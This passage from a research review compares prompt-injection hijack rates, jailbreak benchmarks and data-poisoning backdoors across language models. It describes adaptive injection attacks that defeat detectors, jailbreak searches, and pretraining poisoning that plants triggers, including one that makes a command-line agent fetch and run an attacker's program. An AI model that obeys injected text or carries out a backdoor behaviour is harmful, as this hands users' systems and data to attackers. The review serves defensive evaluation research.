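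The fixed attack hijacked Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of those cases, so hijacking cannot explain even the smaller loss. The benchmark's construction might explain some of it. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that some AgentDojo injections overwrite information the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill it has to pay. The agent then fails the task even if it ignores the attacker. Some automatic checks were also too strict. One required a colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right summary and a second message failed.

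After Bhagwatkar and colleagues repaired both kinds of fault, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. Compared with the benign utility of 83.0% measured before the repairs, the apparent loss fell from about 22 points to 11, though the repairs may have raised the benign score too. Much of what looked like damage from the attack came from missing information or faulty marking.

They found worse problems in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, which put the attacker's tools among the agent's options even when the agent had not selected them. Letting the agent choose its own tools cut the attack success rate from 73.6% to 9.3%. The benchmark also sets the utility score to zero whenever the agent uses an attacker's tool, even if it finishes the user's task. Its scores therefore cannot distinguish hijacked agents that finished the task from those that didn't. InjecAgent reports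 no utility score.

### When the detector does more damage than the attack

Ma and colleagues tested whether defences that stop AgentDojo's fixed injection also stop an attacker who adapts. In AutoDojo, a language model rewrites the injection over six rounds. Its only feedback is the number of cases each version hijacked, which a real attacker could often observe by, for example, counting incoming payments.

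One target was DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent Chinese model. With no defence, the fixed attack hijacked the agent in fewer than 10% of cases. Adding PIGuard, a detector that deletes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them, cut this to zero but reduced the agent's clean utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. The adaptive attack hijacked the defended agent in 8.2% of cases, more often than the fixed attack had hijacked the undefended one. An evaluation that measured only the fixed attack's success rate would have missed both problems and made the detector look completely effective.

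The results for the other five models, all with PIGuard in place, separate the two readings even more clearly.

| Model with PIGuard | Hijack rate, fixed attack | Hijack rate, adaptive attack | Utility under fixed attack | Utility under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% | 30.6% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 5.1% | 33.9% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 4.6% | 26.5% | 32.9% |
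| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 0.0% | 10.5% | 40.9% | 52.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 36.5% | 50.1% |

On all five models, the adaptive attack reduced safety more than the fixed injection did but left task success higher. This is probably because the detector catches the fixed injection and deletes useful text along with it, while an undetected injection leaves the user's material intact. The adaptive attack would therefore have looked milder on a capability test. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that some injections also succeed with less loss of utility because the hijacked agent returns to the user's task.

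Defences that restrict what an agent may do held up better than detectors. CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone, kept GPT-4o-mini's hijack rate at zero under both attacks, but it cut the model's clean utility from 66.7% to 26.3%. ROPE, which blocks an action when a sensitive detail such as a payee comes from untrusted material, also gave strong protection but reduced clean utility much less, to 59.6%. Its hijack rates were 6.4% under the fixed attack and 4.4% under the adaptive one. ROPE and AutoDojo have the same first author.

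The hijack rate also depends on how much of the task the user leaves open. With no defence, the fixed attack hijacked GPT-4o-mini in 43% of cases when the user specified the whole task, such as changing an address to a particular street and number. The rate was 88% when the user asked the agent to do whatever a document listed, though there were only 24 such cases. People presumably delegate more loosely to agents they have found competent. If so, a more capable agent could be hijacked more often in use than a benchmark suggests, even if it is no easier to fool on the same task.

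### Hijack rates for recent frontier models

AI developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Many of the tests come from Gray Swan, a security firm that also works with developers on public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large one on injections hidden in emails, documents and code. Their paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

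Anthropic's models have the most detailed public figures. The rates below come from press reports on Anthropic's system cards and on Gray Swan's tests. The first are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the last are from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and those in between are from VentureBeat.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
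|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Same, 10 attempts | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Same, 100 attempts | 63.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, 200 attempts | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
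| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, 1 attempt by an adaptive attacker | 7.0% (2.1% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

Most of these rows are not comparable. Every attack on Opus 4.6 failed in one setting, but most succeeded in another. The number of attempts matters just as much, and its effect can't be calculated from the single-attempt success rate alone. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

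The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is the clearest sign of progress, since both were evaluated on the same test. The browser result of zero is also impressive, but 129 scenarios cannot rule out rare failures. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers might never fully solve prompt injection.

Progress has also been uneven. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest hijack rate so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, analyzed the same system card and concluded that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections. It also noted comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Both claims about Claude Mythos 5 can be true, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on others.

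### Are more capable models still easier to hijack?

The pattern of 2024 no longer holds. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) ran ten models from several developers through AgentDojo tasks, using seven fixed injections. A case appears to count as a hijack if any of the seven worked. For six of the models, they also pooled the successful attacks from two automated attackers and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours attacking, and tried them all on the banking tasks.

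| Model | Utility under fixed attacks | Hijack rate, fixed attacks | Hijack rate, pooled adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 0.8% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 88.8% | 60.8% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.1% | 32.3% | Not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% | 83.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.4% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
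| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.5% | 1.5% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 63.8% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 50.3% | 14.6% | Not tested |

The rank correlation between utility under attack and the hijack rate for fixed attacks is now −0.33, compared with 0.38 in 2024. Without GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the correlation would be 0.29, because Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi-K2.6 are competent agents that attackers hijack more than half the time. The correlation is also negative, at −0.6, across AutoDojo's five undefended models. None of these correlations is strong enough to conclude that capable models are generally safer.

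The capable models' advantage is much clearer under adaptive attacks. Across the six models, utility under fixed attacks correlates at −0.94 with the adaptive hijack rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 looked almost as safe as Opus 4.7 against fixed injections, but the pooled attacks hijacked Haiku in 97.6% of cases and Opus in 14.3%. AutoDojo's less intensive search had hijacked Haiku in only 1.8% of cases, so even an adaptive test can miss most of a model's vulnerability.

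How often these attacks succeed now seems to depend more on a model's developer than on its general ability. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are both their companies' larger models, yet the fixed attacks hijacked GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 83%. Training could explain such differences, because an attack succeeds only if the model can carry out the attacker's task and also treats the attacker's text as an instruction.

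Zhang and colleagues separated these two requirements by giving models the same injections as text and as pictures of text. They compared open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to do what people ask. For Qwen3.5-9B, tuning raised the hijack rate from 2.4% to 69.0% for text, but only from 0% to 4.8% for pictures. When the researchers trained three other models on harmless instructions in pictures, the success rate of injections in pictures rose by 13 to 19 percentage points.

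The training that makes a model useful can therefore also make it easier to hijack, which fits the 2024 results. But the vulnerability depends on where a model has learned to take instructions from, and a defence can use this without making the model less capable. When Zhang and colleagues converted everything Gemini 3.1 Pro's tools returned into images, its hijack rate halved to 41.5% and its utility under attack rose from 77.7% to 87.4%. The same defence cut Grok 4.3's hijack rate from 32.3% to 23.8%, but its utility fell from 87.1% to 72.7%.

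## Robustness benchmarks compared across language models

Most robustness benchmarks measure either capability failures, by counting the questions a model gets wrong under attack, or safety failures, by counting the harmful requests it fulfils. AgentDojo scores each attack for both kinds of failure. To find out whether models that do well on one kind also do well on the other, researchers have to test many models on both and compare the rankings.

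### Altered questions and harmful requests

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a capability benchmark made by altering questions from GLUE, an older test of language understanding. AdvGLUE's 4,978 questions cover five tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another.

A model should label the invented review "A dull film with one good joke" as negative. An attack of the kind used in AdvGLUE could misspell "dull" as "du1l", swap it for a near-synonym, or add a meaningless web address at the end. A person would still call the review negative, so the attack succeeds if the model calls it positive.

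Most of the alterations in AdvGLUE come from automatic attacks on BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models. The researchers kept the alterations that also fooled models other than the one attacked, then asked people to check them. About 90% of the raw attacks had changed the meaning of a sentence or misled human readers too. ELECTRA, a strong model at the time, averaged 93.2 on ordinary GLUE and 41.7 on AdvGLUE.

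Other capability benchmarks create adversarial examples in different ways. For ANLI, people wrote sentence pairs to fool a current model, researchers trained a stronger model on those pairs, and people then wrote harder ones. AdvGLUE++ uses stronger attacks than AdvGLUE, optimised against open chat models from 2023. PromptBench makes similar changes to the instruction (such as "Decide whether this review is positive"), not the question.

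A jailbreak benchmark applies an attack to each harmful request in a list, such as the 410 in HarmBench. The attack succeeds if the model provides the harmful content. There is no answer key, so another language model usually judges the replies. The ideal reply is a refusal, which takes no skill at the requested task. A model too weak to provide the content can also score well.

### How closely each benchmark follows general ability

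*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined which safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. Developers could use such a benchmark to present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, hence the title. The models are old now, but the study applied the same analysis to both kinds of robustness benchmark.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark would count for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. If B_ij is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and v_j is the weight of that benchmark, then

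$$\text{capability score}_i=\sum_j B_{ij}\,v_j$$

The squares of the weights add up to 1. If there were two equally weighted benchmarks, each weight would be about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-2 7B Chat −1.86 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B −7.56.

Finally, they scored every robustness benchmark so that higher meant more robust, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score. They did the same for image classifiers, using accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, as the capability score. They give correlations as percentages, so 65.5% means 0.655. They treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, two of their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

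| Benchmark | What the attacker wants | Source of the attacks | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Wrong answer | People trying to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Wrong answer | Mostly automatic attacks on BERT and RoBERTa | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Wrong answer | Automatic attacks on three open chat models | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful answer | 1,405 templates written by people | −31.4% |
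| TAP | Harmful answer | A language model that drafts and revises prompts | −42.8% |
| GCG | Harmful answer | A gradient search for text to add to a request | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Wrong label (no attacker) | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| PGD | Wrong label | A gradient search for small changes to pixels | −41.8% |

On the language benchmarks, more capable models were more robust to attacks meant to produce a wrong answer and, if anything, slightly less robust to attacks meant to produce a harmful one.

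However, the high figure for AdvGLUE comes mostly from the ordinary GLUE questions behind it. Ren and colleagues found that scores on those questions already had a correlation of 61.7% with capability, so altering the questions barely changed the relationship. Like utility under attack on AgentDojo, accuracy on AdvGLUE depends partly on how well a model does without an attack. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% under attack, while another's falls from 60% to 54%. The first model gets the better AdvGLUE score, although it lost a third of its correct answers and the other lost only a tenth.

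The correlation for AdvGLUE++ is 16 points lower than for plain GLUE. With only 26 models, that difference could be due to chance, but it is also what we would expect if stronger attacks measured something besides skill.

The negative correlations for jailbreaks are also uncertain. If capability and jailbreak resistance were unrelated, 26 independent models would produce a correlation as strong as the one for GCG or human jailbreaks more than 10% of the time, and one as strong as TAP's about 3% of the time. Models from the same developer are not independent, so the evidence is even weaker. The evidence that capability benchmarks and jailbreaks differ is much stronger than the evidence that capable models are easier to jailbreak.

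### The attacker's goal or the attacker's method

Projected gradient descent (PGD) alters an image so that a classifier mislabels it, here by changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. PGD is a capability attack, yet its result correlates negatively with capability, as the jailbreak results do, so the results do not divide simply between capability and safety.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the important difference may be between static and dynamic attacks. A fixed set of hard questions gets easier as models improve. A dynamic attack can search for each model's own weaknesses, and a better model may have just as many. On this reading, scores on AdvGLUE and ANLI rise with capability because the questions are fixed, not because they aim to cause wrong answers.

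But the jailbreaks in the study were fixed too. They came from HarmBench's transfer sets, whose prompts were developed elsewhere and replayed on every model. Researchers made most of AdvGLUE the same way, by attacking a few models and reusing those attacks on others. If all that mattered was whether an attack was fixed, the GCG prompts should have followed capability about as closely as AdvGLUE did, but their correlations are 94 points apart. The attacker's goal explains that gap better than the method does.

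The choice of image classifiers may also have affected the PGD result. All 63 had undergone adversarial training, which usually lowers accuracy on normal images somewhat. The classifiers with the most intensive adversarial training would then tend to be both the most robust and the least accurate, producing a negative correlation that might not appear among classifiers without adversarial training.

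A better test would run the same search separately on every model, once to cause wrong answers and once to cause harmful ones. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) came close in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They ran GCG separately on each input and each model, and counted only the inputs that the model had handled correctly before the attack, so a model could not look fragile merely because it was bad at the task.

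Most of the models tested were classifiers with no safety training, built from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Larger Pythia models were much harder to fool when classifying film reviews. The attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest, with 7.6 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and less than 20% of the time against the largest, with about 12 billion. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference when the task was comparing the lengths of two words. The results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed.

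These results partly support the static-versus-dynamic reading. When the attacker searched for new attacks, larger models were no longer reliably more robust, even though the attacker was only trying to cause a wrong answer.

Howe and colleagues used the same search to elicit harmful answers from Qwen2.5 chat models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. Resistance rose steadily with model size, which neither reading predicts. They attribute this to safety training, because larger models need fewer examples to learn from it. The evidence comes from one family of models, and the smallest refused only 56% of the requests even without an attack. Still, it shows that weaker models are not always more robust to attacks that have a harmful goal or use a fresh search.

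*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points to a third explanation. It compared the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that GPT-4 did better on AdvGLUE but was more vulnerable to jailbreaks, possibly because it followed misleading instructions more precisely.

One of the capability attacks also worked on both models, but it succeeded more often against GPT-4. In this attack, the examples that precede a question contain a trigger word alongside wrong answers, and the model then gives a wrong answer when the trigger appears in the question. But GPT-4 was less easily misled by examples in which a superficial feature happened to go with the right answer.

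The outcome may therefore depend on which skill the attack exploits. Misspellings should become less effective as models get better at reading, but false instructions and planted patterns could become more effective as models get better at following instructions and patterns, whether the attacker wants a wrong answer or a harmful one. Two models from one developer are too few to establish this, but some attacks on reasoning models show the same tendency.

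### Reasoning models and irrelevant text

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) introduced CatAttack, which adds irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems to try to mislead reasoning models. The method adapts PAIR, a jailbreak search in which one language model writes an attack, reads the target's reply and revises the attack, but the goal is a wrong answer rather than a harmful one.

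Searching for attacks on a reasoning model is slow and expensive, so the search used DeepSeek V3, and the altered problems that misled it were then tried on DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. Of the 1,618 problems V3 had originally solved, the search misled it on 574, and 114 of those altered problems also misled R1. When people checked these apparent successes, only 60% of the altered problems still had their original meaning, and R1 was wrong on about 80% of those. About half of the 114 were therefore genuine successes.

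Three of the additions seemed to work on any problem: advice about saving money, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question that hinted at a wrong answer. The researchers tested them on 225 new problems and report that at least one of the three misled R1 in 4.5% of cases, compared with 1.5% by chance, and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs in 8.0%, compared with about 2.8% by chance.

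As with AgentDojo's four wordings, counting a failure on any of the three probably exaggerates the effect. If the 1.5% is R1's error rate in a single run, three independent runs with no attack at all would produce at least one error in

$$1-(1-0.015)^3\approx4.4\%$$

of cases. The same calculation gives 8.2% for the smaller model. Both figures are almost identical to the reported results.

Separate results for each addition are a fairer measure. The misleading question doubled R1's error rate, and the advice about saving multiplied it by 1.7. The fact about cats did not change the error rate, although according to the paper's summary, adding that fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

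*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason not to rely on a single wrong answer. It describes an automatic search for variants of mathematics problems that make models fail. When one small reasoning model was retested on variants from successful attacks, its accuracy was 54% on one set of problems and 46% on another. Many of these variants were problems that the model solves only some of the time.

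The term "jailbroken" can also mislead, because Rajeev and colleagues apply it to a model that gives a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Their 35% success rate against DeepSeek V3 does not involve harmful requests.

Irrelevant text had a larger effect on the length of the answers. R1's responses more than doubled in length in 16% of the attacked cases, and those of OpenAI's o1 did so in 10%. Later attacks are designed to make models produce needlessly long output. In *Inducing Overthink* (2026), researchers evolved inputs on one open model and then used them on others. These inputs made DeepSeek-R1's output 7.1 times as long on a set of mathematics problems.

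*OverThink* (2025) tested attacks on successive models from o3-mini to GPT-5 and found that better reasoning led models to use more resources under attack. More capable models therefore do worse against this denial-of-service attack, which is a kind of capability attack. A distracting puzzle presumably uses more resources when the model is able and inclined to work on it.

### Safety training, old attacks and small samples

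The link between capability and jailbreak resistance looks different in newer models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and jailbreak resistance with 50 forbidden requests in three published jailbreak templates. The correlation was 0.08 for 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 0.34 in an expanded set of 41. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' inclination towards dangerous behaviour rather than their resistance to jailbreaks, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general ability.

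In 2024, Ren and colleagues found correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. The change of sign since then shows that the negative relationship does not always hold, but not that capable models have become safer, because the models, requests and attacks were all different.

A model's developer matters more to its jailbreak resistance than its capability does. The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability and found that differences between developers had an effect size of 0.57, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the developer determines the ranking). Developers choose how much safety training to give a model, and capability benchmarks do not measure that choice.

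Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in 2023, had a below-average capability score in Ren and colleagues' study, but it gave safe replies to 86.5% of jailbreak attempts in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026). This was the best result of the eight models and settings tested. The newer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave safe replies to 35.4%. Qwen3-8B gave safe replies 75.6% of the time when it answered directly and 52.0% when it reasoned first. By contrast, longer reasoning had made OpenAI's models harder for human testers to jailbreak.

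In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests for help with crimes, Gemma-2B, the smallest model tested, resisted jailbreaks better than much larger ones. It refused between 63% and 92% of the time, depending on the attack, so its good score came more from refusals than from a lack of ability.

Safety training can also get worse from one version of a model to the next. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used evolutionary search to develop jailbreaks separately against each of four generations of Google's open Gemma models. Mitra counted an attack as successful only if a judge model classified the reply as harmful and not a refusal.

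| Model | Parameters | Success of plain harmful requests | Success of attacks evolved on this model | Evolved attacks not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 5.2% | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 5.2% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 11.3% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 4.6% | 12.3% | 33.9% |

Gemma 3 was easier to jailbreak than Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 in all three runs of the search. Three runs are too few for statistical significance, and a larger judge model agreed with only 74% of the "harmful" verdicts that Mitra rechecked. The cause is also unclear, because size, training and the ability to process images all changed between generations. Even so, a developer could not have safely assumed that a larger, newer model would be harder to jailbreak.

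Mitra also replayed the attacks evolved on each model generation against the other three. They succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, compared with 12.3% to 33.7% against the model they evolved on. A benchmark made of transferred jailbreaks can therefore miss most of a model's vulnerability. It can also favour models that are unlike the ones its attacks came from, which is a problem for the jailbreak correlations in *Safetywashing*.

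Attacks also become less effective as developers learn about them. The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues initially used a single well-known role-play jailbreak, but 11 of the 22 models refused every request, so the test could not rank them. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%. But three recent models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the same kinds of requests without them, probably because they had learned to treat jailbreak wording as a warning sign.

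Small samples can produce strong correlations by chance. Wang and colleagues at first found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety scores across seven models. It disappeared when they tested 18, and a quarter of random seven-model subsets of those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The AgentDojo correlations come from between five and ten models, so they could also be due to chance.

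Some of the split that Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* could also come from how the benchmarks are marked. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank the models similarly, and a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. The clearest divide was between benchmarks marked by a language model and all the others. AdvGLUE and ANLI have answer keys, while jailbreak benchmarks mostly use a language model as the judge. PGD is again an exception, since it has an answer key but a negative correlation.

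Safety is also not a single quantity that a capability benchmark could predict. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that eight safety benchmarks, run on 134 models, measured three separate abilities. Capability benchmarks agree much more with one another, though not perfectly. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), every benchmark in the core set contributes to one general factor, but a coding test and a hard knowledge test correlate at only 0.04.

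### What "underestimate" can mean

Attack success rates on capability and safety benchmarks can't be compared directly, because a wrong answer in mathematics and a harmful reply are different kinds of failure. CatAttack misled DeepSeek R1 in 4.5% of cases, while Mitra's search jailbroke Gemma 3 in 33.7%, but this gap doesn't show that capability benchmarks underestimate safety vulnerabilities. Howe and colleagues also found that attack success rose smoothly with the computing power the attacker used, so a tester could reverse the order of the two figures by searching longer for wrong answers.

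Rankings avoid this problem. If a model ranks near the top of a capability benchmark but near the bottom of a jailbreak benchmark, someone who saw only the capability result would underestimate how vulnerable it is compared with other models. But rankings cannot show that capability benchmarks underestimate the vulnerability of all models, because whenever one model ranks too high, another must rank too low.

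Ren and colleagues did not publish the correlation between their capability benchmarks and their jailbreaks, but their figures limit what it could have been. Let r_ac be the correlation between a capability benchmark and the capability score, and r_jc the correlation between jailbreak resistance and the capability score. If all the figures come from the same models, the correlation between the two benchmarks satisfies

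$$r_{aj}\ \le\ r_{ac}\,r_{jc}+\sqrt{(1-r_{ac}^2)(1-r_{jc}^2)}$$

The table gives the highest possible correlation for each pair, calculated here from the published figures. For AdvGLUE and GCG, it is 0.655 × (−0.284) + 0.725, or about 0.54.

| Capability benchmark | Human jailbreaks | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| AdvGLUE | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

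Two ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 in the same study. ANLI and AdvGLUE must have correlated less than that with the jailbreak rankings, so neither could have replaced a jailbreak test for these models, although AdvGLUE++ could in principle have. But if general ability were the only connection between the benchmarks, the correlations would equal the first term of the formula, which is between −0.13 and −0.35 for all nine pairs.

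These limits apply only to the models of 2024. Across 41 newer models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between capability and jailbreak rankings. If ANLI still followed capability as closely as it did in 2024, its correlation with jailbreak rankings could be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.82. They did not run ANLI or AdvGLUE, so their results do not narrow that range.

The rankings support the claim that capability benchmarks are an unreliable guide to jailbreak resistance, but not the stronger claim that these benchmarks consistently make models look safer than they are. GPT-4 scored as more robust than GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE but was easier to jailbreak. Llama-2-7B-Chat would probably rank low on a benchmark that tracks general ability, but it resisted jailbreaks better than several newer models. Larger Qwen2.5 models tended to be harder to jailbreak and harder to fool about film reviews,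 so a capability test would have ranked them in roughly the right order for jailbreak resistance.

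## Damage through training data, noise, compression and fine-tuning

The attacks described so far change only what a finished system reads or senses, but people can also change the model itself. An attacker can secretly add material to its training data, and a developer can accidentally weaken it while making it smaller, faster or better at a particular job. Both kinds of change let researchers check whether a model's skills and its safety limits fail together.

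### Gibberish as a stand-in for harm

In a poisoning attack, someone adds documents to a model's training text. The usual aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Researchers often use a harmless failure, such as gibberish after the trigger. This is a capability attack, but they study it to learn about backdoors that would do real damage.

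Anthropic, which helped run the largest study of this kind, said the study used gibberish because it is easy to measure and shows up during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Compliance with harmful requests is harder to test at that stage because the model has not yet learned to follow instructions or to refuse. Gibberish is a reasonable substitute for harmful behavior only if harmful backdoors are about as easy to plant, and about as hard to remove, as backdoors that produce gibberish.

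In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To plant one of four backdoors or biases in a model, they poisoned 0.1% of its training tokens. They then gave all the models ordinary helpfulness and safety training on unpoisoned data.

| What the attacker wanted | Type of attack | Result after safety training |
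|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Capability | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| The model's confidential instructions after a trigger | Safety | Persisted, most clearly in larger models |
| A preference for one product, or a false belief | Either, depending on the belief | Persisted |
| Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger | Safety | No consistent rise in unsafe replies |

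The gibberish attack still persisted when only 0.001% of the tokens, or one in 100,000, were poisoned. Zhang and colleagues tested these lower poisoning rates only for this attack, because it was their strongest and each test required training a model from scratch.

The researchers concluded that safety training had overwritten the harmful backdoor. But the trigger still often made those models' replies incoherent. The researchers suggested that the models, which had seen only about 5% of the usual training data for their type, may have been too weak to write a coherent answer to a harmful request. If so, the attack failed partly because it required a skill the models lacked, and stronger models might not be protected in the same way.

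### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how the amount of poisoned training data an attacker needs changes with model size. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more clean text.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The extra clean text used to train larger models did not weaken the attack, so an attacker would not need more documents to poison a larger model.

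Souly and colleagues tried to plant only the gibberish backdoor in their 72 models. In a smaller experiment, they made an existing model switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. They did not test whether any backdoor planted in pretraining would survive safety training. Anthropic said in its announcement that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier researchers had found harder to achieve than causing gibberish.

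Souly and colleagues did use harmful behaviour in their fine-tuning tests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused harmful requests, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without poisoned examples.

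The counting rule therefore held for harmful compliance as well as gibberish, at least in fine-tuning. However, the poisoned data came in the last stage of training, so no later safety training could have weakened its effect.

Researchers have continued to use the milder backdoors. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments in a single training run to save compute. They reproduced the 2024 gibberish and prompt-leaking attacks but did not include the one on harmful requests.

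### A harmful action that survives safety training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a directly harmful backdoor in agents that carry out a user's requests by running commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server, which would let the attacker do almost anything on the user's machine.

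The researchers trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% poisoned. Each model then went through full post-training on clean data, covering instruction following, safety and command-line tasks. They tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which could easily appear in a user's own request.

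| Model size | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are the shares of prompts on which the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. A success rate of only 8% per attempt could produce the highest figure, since

$$1-(1-0.08)^{32}\approx0.93$$

That is still a serious vulnerability. A deployed agent would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

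Hu and colleagues conclude that a capability evaluation on clean inputs gives "no hint" of the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they chose the correct first part of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

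Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* that a backdoor for harmful compliance, planted by fine-tuning rather than in pretraining, withstood all seven defences they tested.

### How well gibberish predicted the danger

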